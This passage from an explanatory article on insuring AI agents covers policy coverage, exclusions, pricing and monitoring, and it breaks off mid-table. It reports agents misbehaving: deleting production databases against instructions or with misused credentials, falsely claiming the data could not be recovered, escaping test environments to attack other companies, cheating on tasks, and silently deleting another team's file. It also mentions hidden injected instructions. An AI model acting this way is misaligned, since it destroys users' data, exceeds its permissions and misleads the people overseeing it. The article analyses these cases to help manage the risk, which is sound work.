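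SaaStr would have had its best chance of a payment under a cyber policy, but there was no intruder and the agent had valid access. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures or staff mistakes, and SaaStr could have claimed the cost of restoring its data under one of those. After a successful rollback, that cost would probably have been below the deductible.

The other policies fit less well. SaaStr's professional liability policy would pay if a client sued SaaStr, but no client did. Replit's own professional policy is more relevant, because its insurer might have had to defend Replit if Lemkin had sued over a faulty service. General and product liability policies pay for damage to tangible property, and under the standard US general liability form, electronic data is not tangible property. A directors' policy would matter only if somebody sued SaaStr's leaders, for example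 for giving an agent access to live data.

If the rollback had failed and rebuilding the data had cost $250,000, SaaStr's chance of recovering that money would have depended almost entirely on whether its cyber policy covered accidents as well as attacks.

### Can an authorised agent be an attacker?

Cyber policies often treat an employee who uses a valid login to steal data as an attacker. A policyholder could argue that an agent that misuses its access should be treated the same way. Lemkin had given Replit's agent access to the database but had forbidden it to make changes, so its deletion of data was arguably unauthorised.

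PocketOS, the car rental software company, would have a stronger argument. Its founder, posting as lifeof_jer, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. Because the agent used a token from an unrelated file, the deletion looks much more like the misuse of a stolen key.

Insurers have two good replies. First, a policy may define an attacker as a person or require intent to cause harm. Second, the agent's act may legally be the policyholder's own, and a company can't break into its own database. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in the Perplexity case, but a court deciding an insurance dispute wouldn't have to follow a ruling on anti-hacking laws.

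Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance company Armilla, told Reuters that some losses from agents "will absolutely fall within cyber policies". He thinks the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws. The agent might exploit one, move through the company's systems and expose sensitive data.

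The same deletion can therefore be insured or uninsured depending on its cause. The policyholder can point to an attacker if an outsider hid an instruction in a file that the agent read, but there may be no attacker if the agent misunderstood a legitimate request. The policyholder normally has to show that the loss falls within the policy, so a company without a good log may lose a valid claim.

### Is a step the agent chose an accident?

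General liability policies in the United States usually cover an "occurrence", which the standard form defines as an accident. They exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. An agent's decisions don't fit easily into these categories, because the agent may, in some sense, deliberately choose an action that nobody at the company expected.

Suppose a landlord's heating agent misreads a sensor and raises the boiler's temperature, and the hot water burns a tenant. The insurer might argue that the burn wasn't an accident, since the agent chose the temperature the boiler reached. The landlord can reply that the exclusion concerns what the landlord expected, and that an agent isn't a legal person whose intentions count as the landlord's. The landlord's argument seems better, but American courts already disagree about whether a deliberate act with an unintended result is an accident.

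The landlord's claim is weaker if the problem has happened before. If the agent overheated the boiler in March and the landlord read the alert but left the agent running, the insurer could argue that the landlord expected the burn in April. Mere carelessness, such as setting the limits badly, shouldn't defeat the claim, because people buy liability insurance largely to cover carelessness.

### One event or a hundred?

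Most policies apply deductibles and limits to each event or claim, and include clauses that combine related losses. If an agent makes the same kind of mistake all week, it may be unclear how many events occurred.

Suppose a wholesaler's agent wrongly cancels 100 customers' orders over a week. Each customer claims $5,000, and the policy covers claims of this kind, so the total loss is $500,000. For each event, the insurer pays the amount above the deductible, up to a limit of $250,000:

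Payment per event = the smaller of (loss − deductible) and $250,000, or nothing if the loss is below the deductible

The insurer pays at most $1 million for the year. The table shows its total payment under two deductibles. The middle row applies if the log shows that five faulty stock files caused the cancellations, 20 each.

| How the parties count the cancellations | Insurer pays with a $25,000 deductible | Insurer pays with a $1,000 deductible |
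|---|---|---|
| One event of $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Five events of $100,000 | $375,000 | $495,000 |
| 100 events of $5,000 | $0 | $400,000 |

With the high deductible, the wholesaler recovers nothing if every cancellation counts as a separate event, while with the low one it recovers least if they all count as a single event. Neither side can know in advance which interpretation will favour it, and after a loss each may argue for the one that does.

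Courts have often decided whether losses count as one event by looking at how close together they were in time and place. Trout and colleagues think these tests fit digital losses poorly, and note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that policies specify what links AI losses, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss. If a general weakness in the model were enough to link losses, a year of otherwise unrelated mistakes could count as one event with one $250,000 limit.

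The same question arises when a chatbot gives 100 customers the same wrong answer, but it is harder to settle for agents because each mistake may have a different immediate cause, and an early mistake can lead to later ones.

### Silent coverage, and how insurers are responding

A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI may still cover an AI loss under its general terms. Insurers call this silent coverage. Rosanes reports, citing a study by Trout and colleagues, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies. AIUC, the company behind the study, certifies and insures agents, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this exposure.

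Silent coverage can protect a deployer at no extra cost, but the deployer may have to go to court to find out whether the coverage exists. Trout and colleagues add that insurers cannot properly price a risk they haven't identified, measure their exposure to it, or learn from claims they don't record as AI losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

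Cyber insurers are now revising their policy wording. Reuters reported in August 2026 that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among those reviewing their policies, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had left test environments and attacked other companies. None of those incidents caused reported damage. Reuters found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

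These clarifications help most when AI plays a part in an ordinary cyberattack. QBE's head of cyber said that its policies still cover losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. In September, Beazley introduced a "clarifying endorsement" (a policy amendment) about AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Coverage could still be in doubt in a case like SaaStr's, which involved no attack and no conventional incident.

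Some executives told Reuters that parts of the industry are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply to failures of a single AI model that affect many companies at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a "non-cyber event". If many insurers adopt that view, cyber policies will exclude some of the losses that most clearly distinguish agents from chatbots.

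### Does an exclusion for content apply to an agent?

Exclusions have spread faster in other kinds of insurance. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most US general liability policies are based. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements that exclude generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of each:

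- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

Insurers including W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

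CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that has learned from data and has the "ability to create content or responses", including text and code. This definition fits chatbots well and probably also covers most current agents, because it depends on what a system can produce rather than what it was doing when the harm occurred. An agent built on a language model can write text, and even its payment requests are generated text.

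The landlord whose agent overheated the boiler might argue that hot water, not AI-generated content, burned the tenant. American courts also tend to interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. However, the endorsements exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and many courts require only a loose causal connection for those words to apply. The landlord would probably lose if the policy included CG 40 47.

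The exclusion might not apply if the boiler's controller used an older kind of AI that predicts temperatures but cannot generate content, even though it could burn a tenant in the same way. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire production run of faulty goods. Whether ISO's exclusion applied would depend on the system's ability to generate content, which has little to do with the danger. Trout and colleagues raise the related objection that the definition does not distinguish systems that return content from systems that take actions, although their risks differ.

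The ISO endorsements probably remove less coverage for agents' actions than they first appear to. Unwanted purchases, mistaken refunds and deleted databases aren't bodily injury or damage to tangible property, so general liability insurance would rarely have paid for them. The endorsements remove more useful protection from a business that publishes AI-written advertising. They matter most for agents that control equipment or publish statements about people.

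### Broader exclusions

Berkley's "absolute" exclusion leaves much less room for argument. It is written for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies. Fiduciary policies cover people who manage employee benefits. Jones Day (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes systems that generate "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". The EU's AI Act uses very similar language. Berkley's definition clearly covers an agent that pays refunds, and it would cover the vision system too.

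Policyholder Pulse says the exclusion applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. It also applies to claims about a company's statements on AI, alleged violations of AI laws, and demands to investigate AI risks. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that it applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A consultant who relied on a supplier's report could therefore lose cover if the supplier had used a chatbot to write it.

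In *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, Dubose and Van Houten (2026) object to another wording, which excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. If an architect uses a chatbot to tidy up an email about a roof, and the roof later leaks because of a mistake in the architect's own drawings, the client's claim arguably involves generative AI, even though AI had nothing to do with the leak. A court might reject that interpretation, but the architect would have to pay lawyers to argue against it. Dubose and Van Houten practise in insurance recovery, so their clients benefit from narrow exclusions.

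### Should insurers exclude what they can't yet price?

The case for exclusions is that insurers never agreed to take on this risk and have little loss history to price it with. Lyons argues that AI can turn a single error into thousands of identical claims. If an insurer pays those claims under old policies, it eventually has to raise prices for everyone, including businesses that don't use agents. An exclusion also makes clear to policyholders before a loss that they aren't covered. Trout and colleagues regard exclusions as a healthy correction for this reason, but warn that they leave insurers with no experience of AI claims and no clear way back into the market.

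The main objection comes from the insurance broker Marsh. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned in October of "real confusion and uncertainty". He noted that there had been very few claims so far. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that when AI is a development of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has a reason to want insurers to keep offering broad cover.

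Doyle's point about the small number of claims is hard to assess. Rosanes cites a survey by Gallagher, another broker, in which one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already suffered losses linked to AI. Claims can still be few, because policyholders don't file a claim when the loss is below the deductible or when they assume the insurer won't pay.

Marsh's objection is convincing against exclusions for any use of AI. As more employees use AI for routine work, such an exclusion could apply to almost every claim against a professional firm. The objection is less convincing against an exclusion limited to agents that can make payments or delete data without approval. An underwriter can find out whether a company has such an agent, and the company can decide whether to buy separate cover for it. Even a narrow exclusion would cause disputes about causation unless the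 company kept good logs.

### AI coverage on sale

Affirmative coverage is insurance whose wording explicitly includes certain AI losses. Most such products now on sale are additions to existing policies or specialist AI policies.

| Type of cover | Examples | What the insurer pays for | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified cyber policy | Beazley, QBE | Cyber incidents in which AI played a part | Within the limit of the cyber policy |
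| AI wording added to an existing policy | CFC (technology, professional and cyber policies); AXA XL (cyber) | AI-related losses that the added wording describes | Within the limit of the main policy, often with a lower limit for AI |
| Specialist AI cover | Armilla, Munich Re's aiSure | Depending on the product, a model that underperforms, gives false output or infringes intellectual property rights | Up to $50 million for the largest standalone policies |

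National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* notes that Armilla launched its product in partnership with Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The $50 million figure comes from Trout and colleagues, who say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. They also describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

Many of the triggers describe what a model produces, not what an agent does. It is unclear whether a policy that pays for "false or misleading output" covers the deletion of a database. SaaStr might have been able to claim for the agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered, but that statement didn't cause the deletion. Cover for underperformance could work better if the contract defined good performance to include obeying an instruction to change nothing. A deployer should ask for wording that names unauthorised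 payments, deletions and commitments, and that applies even when the agent had valid access.

### How many businesses want it?

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports the best-known survey of demand, by the Geneva Association, an international association of insurance companies. In February 2025, the association surveyed 600 people, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% wanted insurance for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would increase their insurance spending by at least 10% to get it.

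Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. Respondents weren't committing any money, and they all worked for organisations that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years. The survey asked about generative AI in general, not agents, and it predates most of the incidents and exclusions described here.

Over 70% of medium-sized and large companies said they would pay at least 10% more, compared with under 40% of the smallest. Cybersecurity was the risk that most respondents wanted to insure. The most popular solution was to add AI to cyber policies, although over 40% also saw a place for standalone cover. Demand was higher among companies that had suffered severe AI failures, so the companies most interested in buying cover may also be the most likely to claim.

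More than 60% of medium-sized and large companies believed their existing policies covered generative AI risks. Some were probably relying on silent coverage, which they could lose at their next renewal if their insurer adds an exclusion.

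## How can an insurer price an agent's risk?

In most kinds of insurance, insurers start from past claims when they set a price. Agents have led to few claims so far, and last year's claims may be a poor guide to the risk of this year's agents, so researchers and insurers are trying to price explicit cover for agents from logs and test results instead.

### How past claims become a premium

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops against burglary. Last year 200 of them claimed an average of $5,000 each. The chance of a claim was 2%, so the expected cost per shop was $100. If the insurer needs 30% of every premium for expenses and profit, it charges $100 ÷ 0.7, or about $143. It then charges more in areas with many burglaries and less for shops with alarms.

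This method requires many claims. Chance alone typically moves a count of 200 claims by about 7%, and a count of four by about 50%. An insurer needs about 1,080 claims to be 90% confident that the measured frequency is within 5% of the true one. No insurer is likely to have that many for refund agents.

Pricing from past losses also assumes that next year will resemble last year. Providers replace their models several times a year, and the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling every few months. Trout and colleagues therefore expect tables of past losses to lag behind current agents, even once insurers have more claims data.

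Finally, an agent's risk can grow during the policy, whereas a burglary insurer can assume that the shop will stay much the same. A shop that insures a refund agent with a $50 limit in January might raise the limit to $500 in March and let the agent charge customers' cards in June. The insurer would then be covering a much larger risk at the price set in January. Trout and colleagues add, from anecdotal data, that a company's use of AI tends to jump when the company moves from a pilot to everyday operation.

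Insurers can price a risk before they have many claims. Zhu points out that cyber insurers started with estimates of what each customer could lose, imagined scenarios and catastrophe models, long before they had extensive claims data. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers priced their risk remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data. But Trout and colleagues also estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes roughly 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for agents, so an agent insurer has much less time to correct a wrong estimate.

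### Customers who know more than their insurer

Adverse selection occurs when a price attracts mainly the customers who will cost more than they pay. Suppose half of the shops that want cover have careful controls and expected losses of $200 a year, while the other half have expected losses of $1,800. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each shop at least $1,000 to break even. The careful shops find this too expensive and leave, so the insurer's average cost rises to $1,800 and it loses $800 on each remaining customer. If it raises the price to $1,800, it breaks even but no longer insures any careful shops.

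The differences between agents can be much larger than that. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, nearly 80 times the lowest rate. An insurer can't price an agent by its provider's name, because the rates vary widely even among Google's models.

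Many cheats only fool a test, but others could lead to a claim, so an insurer can't treat a cheating rate as a loss rate. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates also depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran 475 cybersecurity tests on each of several models, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four of them. The models and tasks were different from Gray Swan's, so the narrower range doesn't contradict Gray Swan's, but an insurer can't apply a rate from one test to another. It also can't assume that one agent's rate holds for a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents,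 in which agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Moral hazard is a change in behaviour caused by somebody else paying for the loss. Suppose a shop spends $6,000 a year on having a clerk approve large refunds, and this prevents $10,000 of losses. Without insurance, the shop should keep the approvals. If a policy pays 90% of the losses, the approvals save the shop only $1,000, so it saves money by dropping them, and the insurer then pays $9,000 more.

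If the insurer can see whether approvals are on, it can solve this problem with a discount. A $7,000 reduction for keeping the clerk leaves both the shop and the insurer $2,000 better off than if the shop dropped approvals. If the insurer can't see the setting, a shop could take the discount and switch approvals off anyway. This is easier with an agent than with a burglar alarm, because it only requires changing one setting.

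### Pricing each task from its trace

Xu and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for pricing agents. They argue that the insurer should price each "customer-task-trace episode", meaning one task an agent performs for one customer and the record of what it did, rather than the model or the company. The same deletion might cost nothing in a test folder and $250,000 in a bank's payment records, so an insurer can infer little about the possible loss from the model's name.

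The method sorts each action in the trace by type, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting, then uses fixed rules to score it on five features. The last column shows the scores for the main example, in which a coding agent changes a company's live database without a trial run.

| Feature | What it measures | Score for the database change |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo, from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion | 0.90 |
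| Blast radius | How many files, records or outsiders the action affects | 0.70, after rescaling |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the agent is likely to be about the right action | 0.40 |
| Timing | Where in the task the action comes, which affects whether anyone can still catch a mistake | 0.80 |
| Attribution | How clearly the evidence would show that the agent caused the loss | 0.90 |

The action's risk score is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted average of the other four features. With the weights for coding tasks, the database change scores:

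0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62

The rest of an action's score is multiplied by its irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero however many records it touches. The score for the whole trace gives 60% weight to the average action score and 40% to the scores of the riskiest actions, so that averaging over hundreds of harmless actions doesn't hide a dangerous one. A standard S-shaped curve converts the trace score into a probability of a loss.

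The insurer can then calculate what it expects to pay for the episode:

L = *p* × *v* × (1 − *r*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

- L is the expected claim, and *p* is the probability that a loss occurs.
- *v* is a discount between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence ties the loss to the agent.
- *r* is the share of the loss that the user retains, meaning pays personally.
- *S* is the size of the loss if one occurs.
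- *D* is the deductible.
- *C* is the most that the policy pays.
- E means the average over all the sizes that the loss might have.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a $60,000 loss, *v* is 0.9 and the user retains 10%. The policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit. After the deductible, $50,000 remains, which is below the limit. Subtracting the user's 10% share leaves $45,000, and multiplying by *v*, the discount for evidence, gives $40,500. A 2% chance of paying $40,500 has an expected cost of $810. If the insurer adds 20% for expenses and profit, it charges $972.

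An insurer can't know the trace of a task before the agent starts work. Xu and colleagues therefore set the price using traces from completed tasks. The unfinished trace of the current task can only trigger a safeguard agreed in advance, such as a human review. They also suggest a premium that rises or falls during the task. A user could avoid an increase by stopping the agent just before a risky step and starting again, so the contract would have to charge for the risk at the moment of the warning.

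The method is meant only for agents with a defined role, which fixes the kind of task and limits the permissions. The more features an insurer has to learn about, the more past episodes it needs. A refund agent with four tools can build up a history of comparable episodes, but a general assistant that both books flights and edits contracts may never do so.

### The charge for extreme losses

The $972 premium would cover the average loss, but an insurer also needs money for bad years. Xu and colleagues add a charge based on the average payout in the costliest 5% of cases, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk, or CVaR₉₅:

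Premium = (1 + loading) × L + λ × CVaR₉₅

Here λ (lambda) sets how heavily the insurer charges for extreme losses. In the example, two of every 100 episodes cost the insurer $40,500 each and the rest cost nothing. The five costliest episodes include both losses, so their average loss is $16,200. If λ is 0.3, one of the values that Xu and colleagues test, the insurer adds 0.3 × $16,200, or $4,860, and the premium rises from $972 to $5,832.

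That charge is calculated as if each episode were the only one the insurer covered. With 10,000 similar and independent episodes, the insurer would expect about 200 losses, and an average of about 229 in the worst 5% of years. CVaR₉₅ per episode would be only $927, and the premium about $1,250. Pooling therefore lowers the premium substantially, unless one fault causes many of the losses at once.

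The extra charge for extreme losses is also a large part of the price in the database example. The task puts $29,200 at stake, and the formula gives a 22.1% chance of loss, so the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, of which about $5,500 is the extra charge. It would make little sense for a company to pay that premium to insure one task when, by the paper's figures, an engineer could review the change for about $80. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop and check the agent's work than for setting a price.

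The estimated chance of loss is also sensitive to small choices. The example counts only the worst of the ten actions as the "riskiest actions", which gives 22%. Averaging the worst two would lower that to about 13%.

In simulations, the extra charge reduced the risk that premiums would fall short of claims and administrative costs, but did not eliminate it. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered these costs in 23.8% of simulated portfolios, compared with 1.7% under a rival formula. With λ at 1, they did so in 79.8%, so about a fifth of the insurers would still have needed outside capital or reinsurance (insurance for insurers). But at that price, only 51.5% of the simulated episodes were still worth insuring. Adding safeguards such as review raised this share to 67.5%.

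### How much of the pricing result comes from the rules?

Xu and colleagues report that, on simulated cases, pricing from traces had an average error of $569, compared with $17,700 when every user of a product was charged the same price. Much of this 97% reduction is due to how they built the simulation.

In the paper's simulation, each task had a hidden probability of failure. The features of the task's trace were generated by adding a little random noise to that probability, which also set the "true" expected loss that the insurer had to predict. The trace therefore contained most of the answer. As the paper stresses, no actual outcomes leaked, but the test mainly shows that the formula can recover a number that its designers had put into the data.

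The flat price is also easy to improve on. In the simulation's settings, the average expected loss is about $75,000 for a financial task, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $290 for a document task. The overall average is about $20,000, so charging everyone that amount would overcharge document customers by almost $20,000 and undercharge financial ones by about $55,000. These gaps closely match the unfairness that, according to the paper, trace pricing removes. An insurer could remove most of it by asking one question about what the agent does.

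Using real traces makes the test only partly harder. The researchers took 1,000 coding-agent traces from SWE-smith, a public collection, and used their own rules to assign customer types, asset values and losses. Pricing errors again fell sharply, by 69% for financial customers and by at least 93% for the other three types, even when the researchers had set the prices without using that type of customer. But no customer had actually lost money, and the assigned losses came from many of the same inputs as the prices, so close agreement is unsurprising.

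The expert review gives limited reassurance. One expert reviewed 300 labels that another expert had suggested and accepted 295 unchanged, so anchoring may have raised the agreement. The final risk categories matched the automatic rules in 92.7% of cases. Reviewers fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The paper acknowledges that the review doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

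The most independent test measured how well the trace could predict which of 5,000 real coding tasks had failed, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. The trace model achieved 0.637, while a simple model that only counted which tools the agent used achieved 0.658. The paper's combined trace score, which sets *p* in the pricing formula, achieved just 0.548 by itself. Xu and colleagues prefer their model because a claims handler can explain its scores to a customer. That is a reasonable advantage, but a premium based on such a weak signal would still overcharge or undercharge many customers. The test also covered failed coding tasks, which are not the same as insured losses.

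The reduction in extreme losses comes from intervening in risky tasks, not from better pricing. The system sent a task for review or another safeguard when the expected saving exceeded the cost, which happened in 18.8% of the 1,000 real traces. This cut CVaR₉₅, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, by 72% to about $3,100. A simpler rule that stopped every dangerous type of tool intervened in 25.7% of tasks and left a CVaR₉₅ of about $5,000. Choosing tasks by expected loss therefore seems better than banning types of action. But nobody reviewed these tasks while they were running, so the calculation relies on an assumption about how much of the loss a safeguard would prevent. Human review may prevent less than assumed, since most human testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

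### Performance tests instead of past claims

Trout and colleagues propose a more practical starting point, which is to test the agent that the customer actually uses. Trout, the lead author, works for the AI insurance company AIUC, which would benefit if insurers adopted this approach. Their co-authors include staff of insurers, AI companies and universities. Their premium formula starts like the one for burglary:

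Expected loss = severity × probability × use

The insurer then adjusts for the agent's safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers claim at once, and adds its profit.

An insurer can use performance tests to estimate the probability of a loss. Suppose a shop's agent handles 200,000 refunds a year, and a tester gives it 10,000 simulated ones. The agent overpays 12 of them by an average of $90. At that rate, the shop can expect 240 overpayments a year, costing $21,600. The insurer can make this estimate without any past claims and repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

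An insurer can estimate severity partly from the cost of similar human errors and partly from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do harm. If testers try for a week to obtain a $5,000 refund and the payment service refuses every time, the insurer has some evidence that one mistake can't cost that much.

Tests are much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose the shop's agent could also delete the order database, which would cost $400,000, as much as 18 years of overpayments. The tester would need about 600,000 simulated refunds without a deletion to be 95% confident that the agent would cause fewer than one deletion a year on average. An insurer is better off checking whether the agent's account has permission to delete the database.

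Once test scores affect premiums, companies have a reason to tune their agents to the tests. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Insurers would probably have to do the same.

Many cyber insurers used to rely on a questionnaire that the customer filled in once a year. Trout and colleagues propose more frequent checks instead. Auditors would examine the whole organisation each year, and testers would re-examine the agent about every three months, with time for the customer to fix problems before a second inspection. Later, model providers and cloud companies would send insurers telemetry, which is data that a running system transmits automatically. It might include the number of payments and deletions, the model version and whether the customer has switched off safety filters.

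Evidence from cyber insurance suggests that this could reduce losses, but doesn't show by how much. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. However, the businesses that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with. The paper also acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security.

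### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

If agents are becoming safer, an insurer that relies on old claims will charge too much. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents involving advanced AI fell by about 80% per unit of use between 2023 and 2025. Their index of incidents rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level, while their index of use rose to 19.3 times its 2023 level. Because total incidents still increased, an insurer that charged a fixed price per company would have seen its claims rise.

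The estimate is rough, as the paper states. The incident index combines press reports, lawsuits, account bans and other company disclosures, so it counts some harms that providers prevented. The use index mostly reflects consumers chatting with AI models rather than businesses running agents. There are only three yearly figures. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources, but all of those versions share most of these weaknesses.

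A narrower comparison shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some of the progress. An insurer cannot learn from either comparison how often a refund agent pays the wrong customer.

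The worst losses appear to be growing. Trout and colleagues contrast the refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot with recent wrongful-death lawsuits, some of which they think could settle for tens of millions of dollars. If incidents per use fall by 80% but the average loss becomes five times as large, the expected loss per use stays the same. The insurer would also need more capital, because it would be paying fewer but larger claims.

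### What is the equivalent of a mile for an office agent?

Driverless cars also make decisions continuously without anyone approving each one, but they produce the kind of data that insurers need. Miles have long been the measure of exposure on the road. Trout and colleagues partly credit insurers' safety research for a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the 20th century. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, can compare its injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers, and its own analyses show fewer. Waymo has an interest in that result, but outsiders can understand what it measured.

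A system isn't impossible to price just because it acts continuously. Driverless cars are easier to price because they all do roughly the same job, odometers measure their exposure, and injury crashes are hard to hide. But miles can differ in risk, so an insurer couldn't tell from a good record on city streets how the same cars would handle roadworks on a freeway.

An office agent has no odometer, but an insurer could count several things.

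| Possible unit | Why it might work | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of running time | Easy to record | An agent may sit idle for an hour or make a thousand payments |
| Tokens | Providers already count them for billing | A model that reasons at length uses more tokens without taking more actions |
| Tool calls | The harness already records them | Most are harmless look-ups |
| Completed tasks | Close to what the business wants from the agent | One task may be a $20 refund and another a month's bookkeeping |
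| Actions that are hard to undo, weighted by what is at stake | Closest to the possible loss | Somebody has to define and value them for each kind of job |

The last unit seems best for insurance. For the refund desk, the unit could be each $1,000 the agent pays out, and for a coding agent it could be each change to a live system. Insurers would then need separate rates for different jobs, as they do for taxis and tractors. This fits Xu and colleagues' argument that an insurer can price defined roles but not agents in general. A general assistant would need several units at once.

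Insurers also have to count the errors, which may be harder than counting the actions. A customer who receives $1,800 instead of $180 may keep quiet, and the shop may never notice. Public reports don't solve this problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI model rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint, so an insurer can't tell from them how often agents make severe errors.

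### What monitoring by insurers costs

An insurer that wants this information must collect it from its customers' systems. Telemetry could reveal how many refunds a shop pays and which suppliers its agent contacts. Trout and colleagues also suggest that providers share how customers structure their standing instructions to the model, along with anonymised summaries of what the agent produces. Some businesses treat those instructions as trade secrets. A shop might reasonably worry that the data will leak or that the insurer will search it for a reason to reject a claim.

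Insurers could do much of their work without the agent's full log. To price the refund desk's risk, an insurer needs the number and value of refunds, the permission settings, the model version and the share of payments that a person approved. It doesn't need customers' names or messages unless there is a claim. The shop could keep the full log and send only totals, although the insurer would then need an occasional audit to check them.

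Monitoring can also reassure people more than it should. A dashboard may show that approvals are switched on without showing that the clerk approves everything. Automated checks also miss things. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because the model that reviews the records may overlook some cases. A deployer with a certificate and a lower premium may conclude that the agent is safe and supervise it less, which would be moral hazard created by the monitoring.

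Insurers may already be overconfident about how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed it adequately. In a separate survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, and good underwriters may have picked the better customers, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

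An insurer loses money when its checks are wrong, unlike an auditor, who gets paid either way, so it has a reason to test whether a safeguard works instead of only recording that it exists. For example, an insurer could offer a discount for having a person approve the agent's actions, and base its size on how many planted errors the reviewer catches.

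## Can one fault cause losses for many policyholders at once?

An insurer could inspect every customer's agent, charge each customer the right price and still fail if the agents all went wrong on the same day. Insurance works because most losses are independent, so one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. An insurer that covers 10,000 shops against burglary might expect to pay about $1 million a year in claims. If the burglaries are unconnected, chance typically moves that total by only about $70,000. But if every shop had the same lock and thieves learned to open it, the insurer could owe each shop $5,000, or $50 million in all, after collecting about $1.4 million in premiums. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once.

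### What agents have in common

Two shops that have never dealt with each other may run refund agents on the same model, host them with the same cloud company and connect them to the same payment tool. The table lists the main causes of accumulation that Trout and colleagues describe.

| Common cause | Example | What has limited the harm so far |
|---|---|---|
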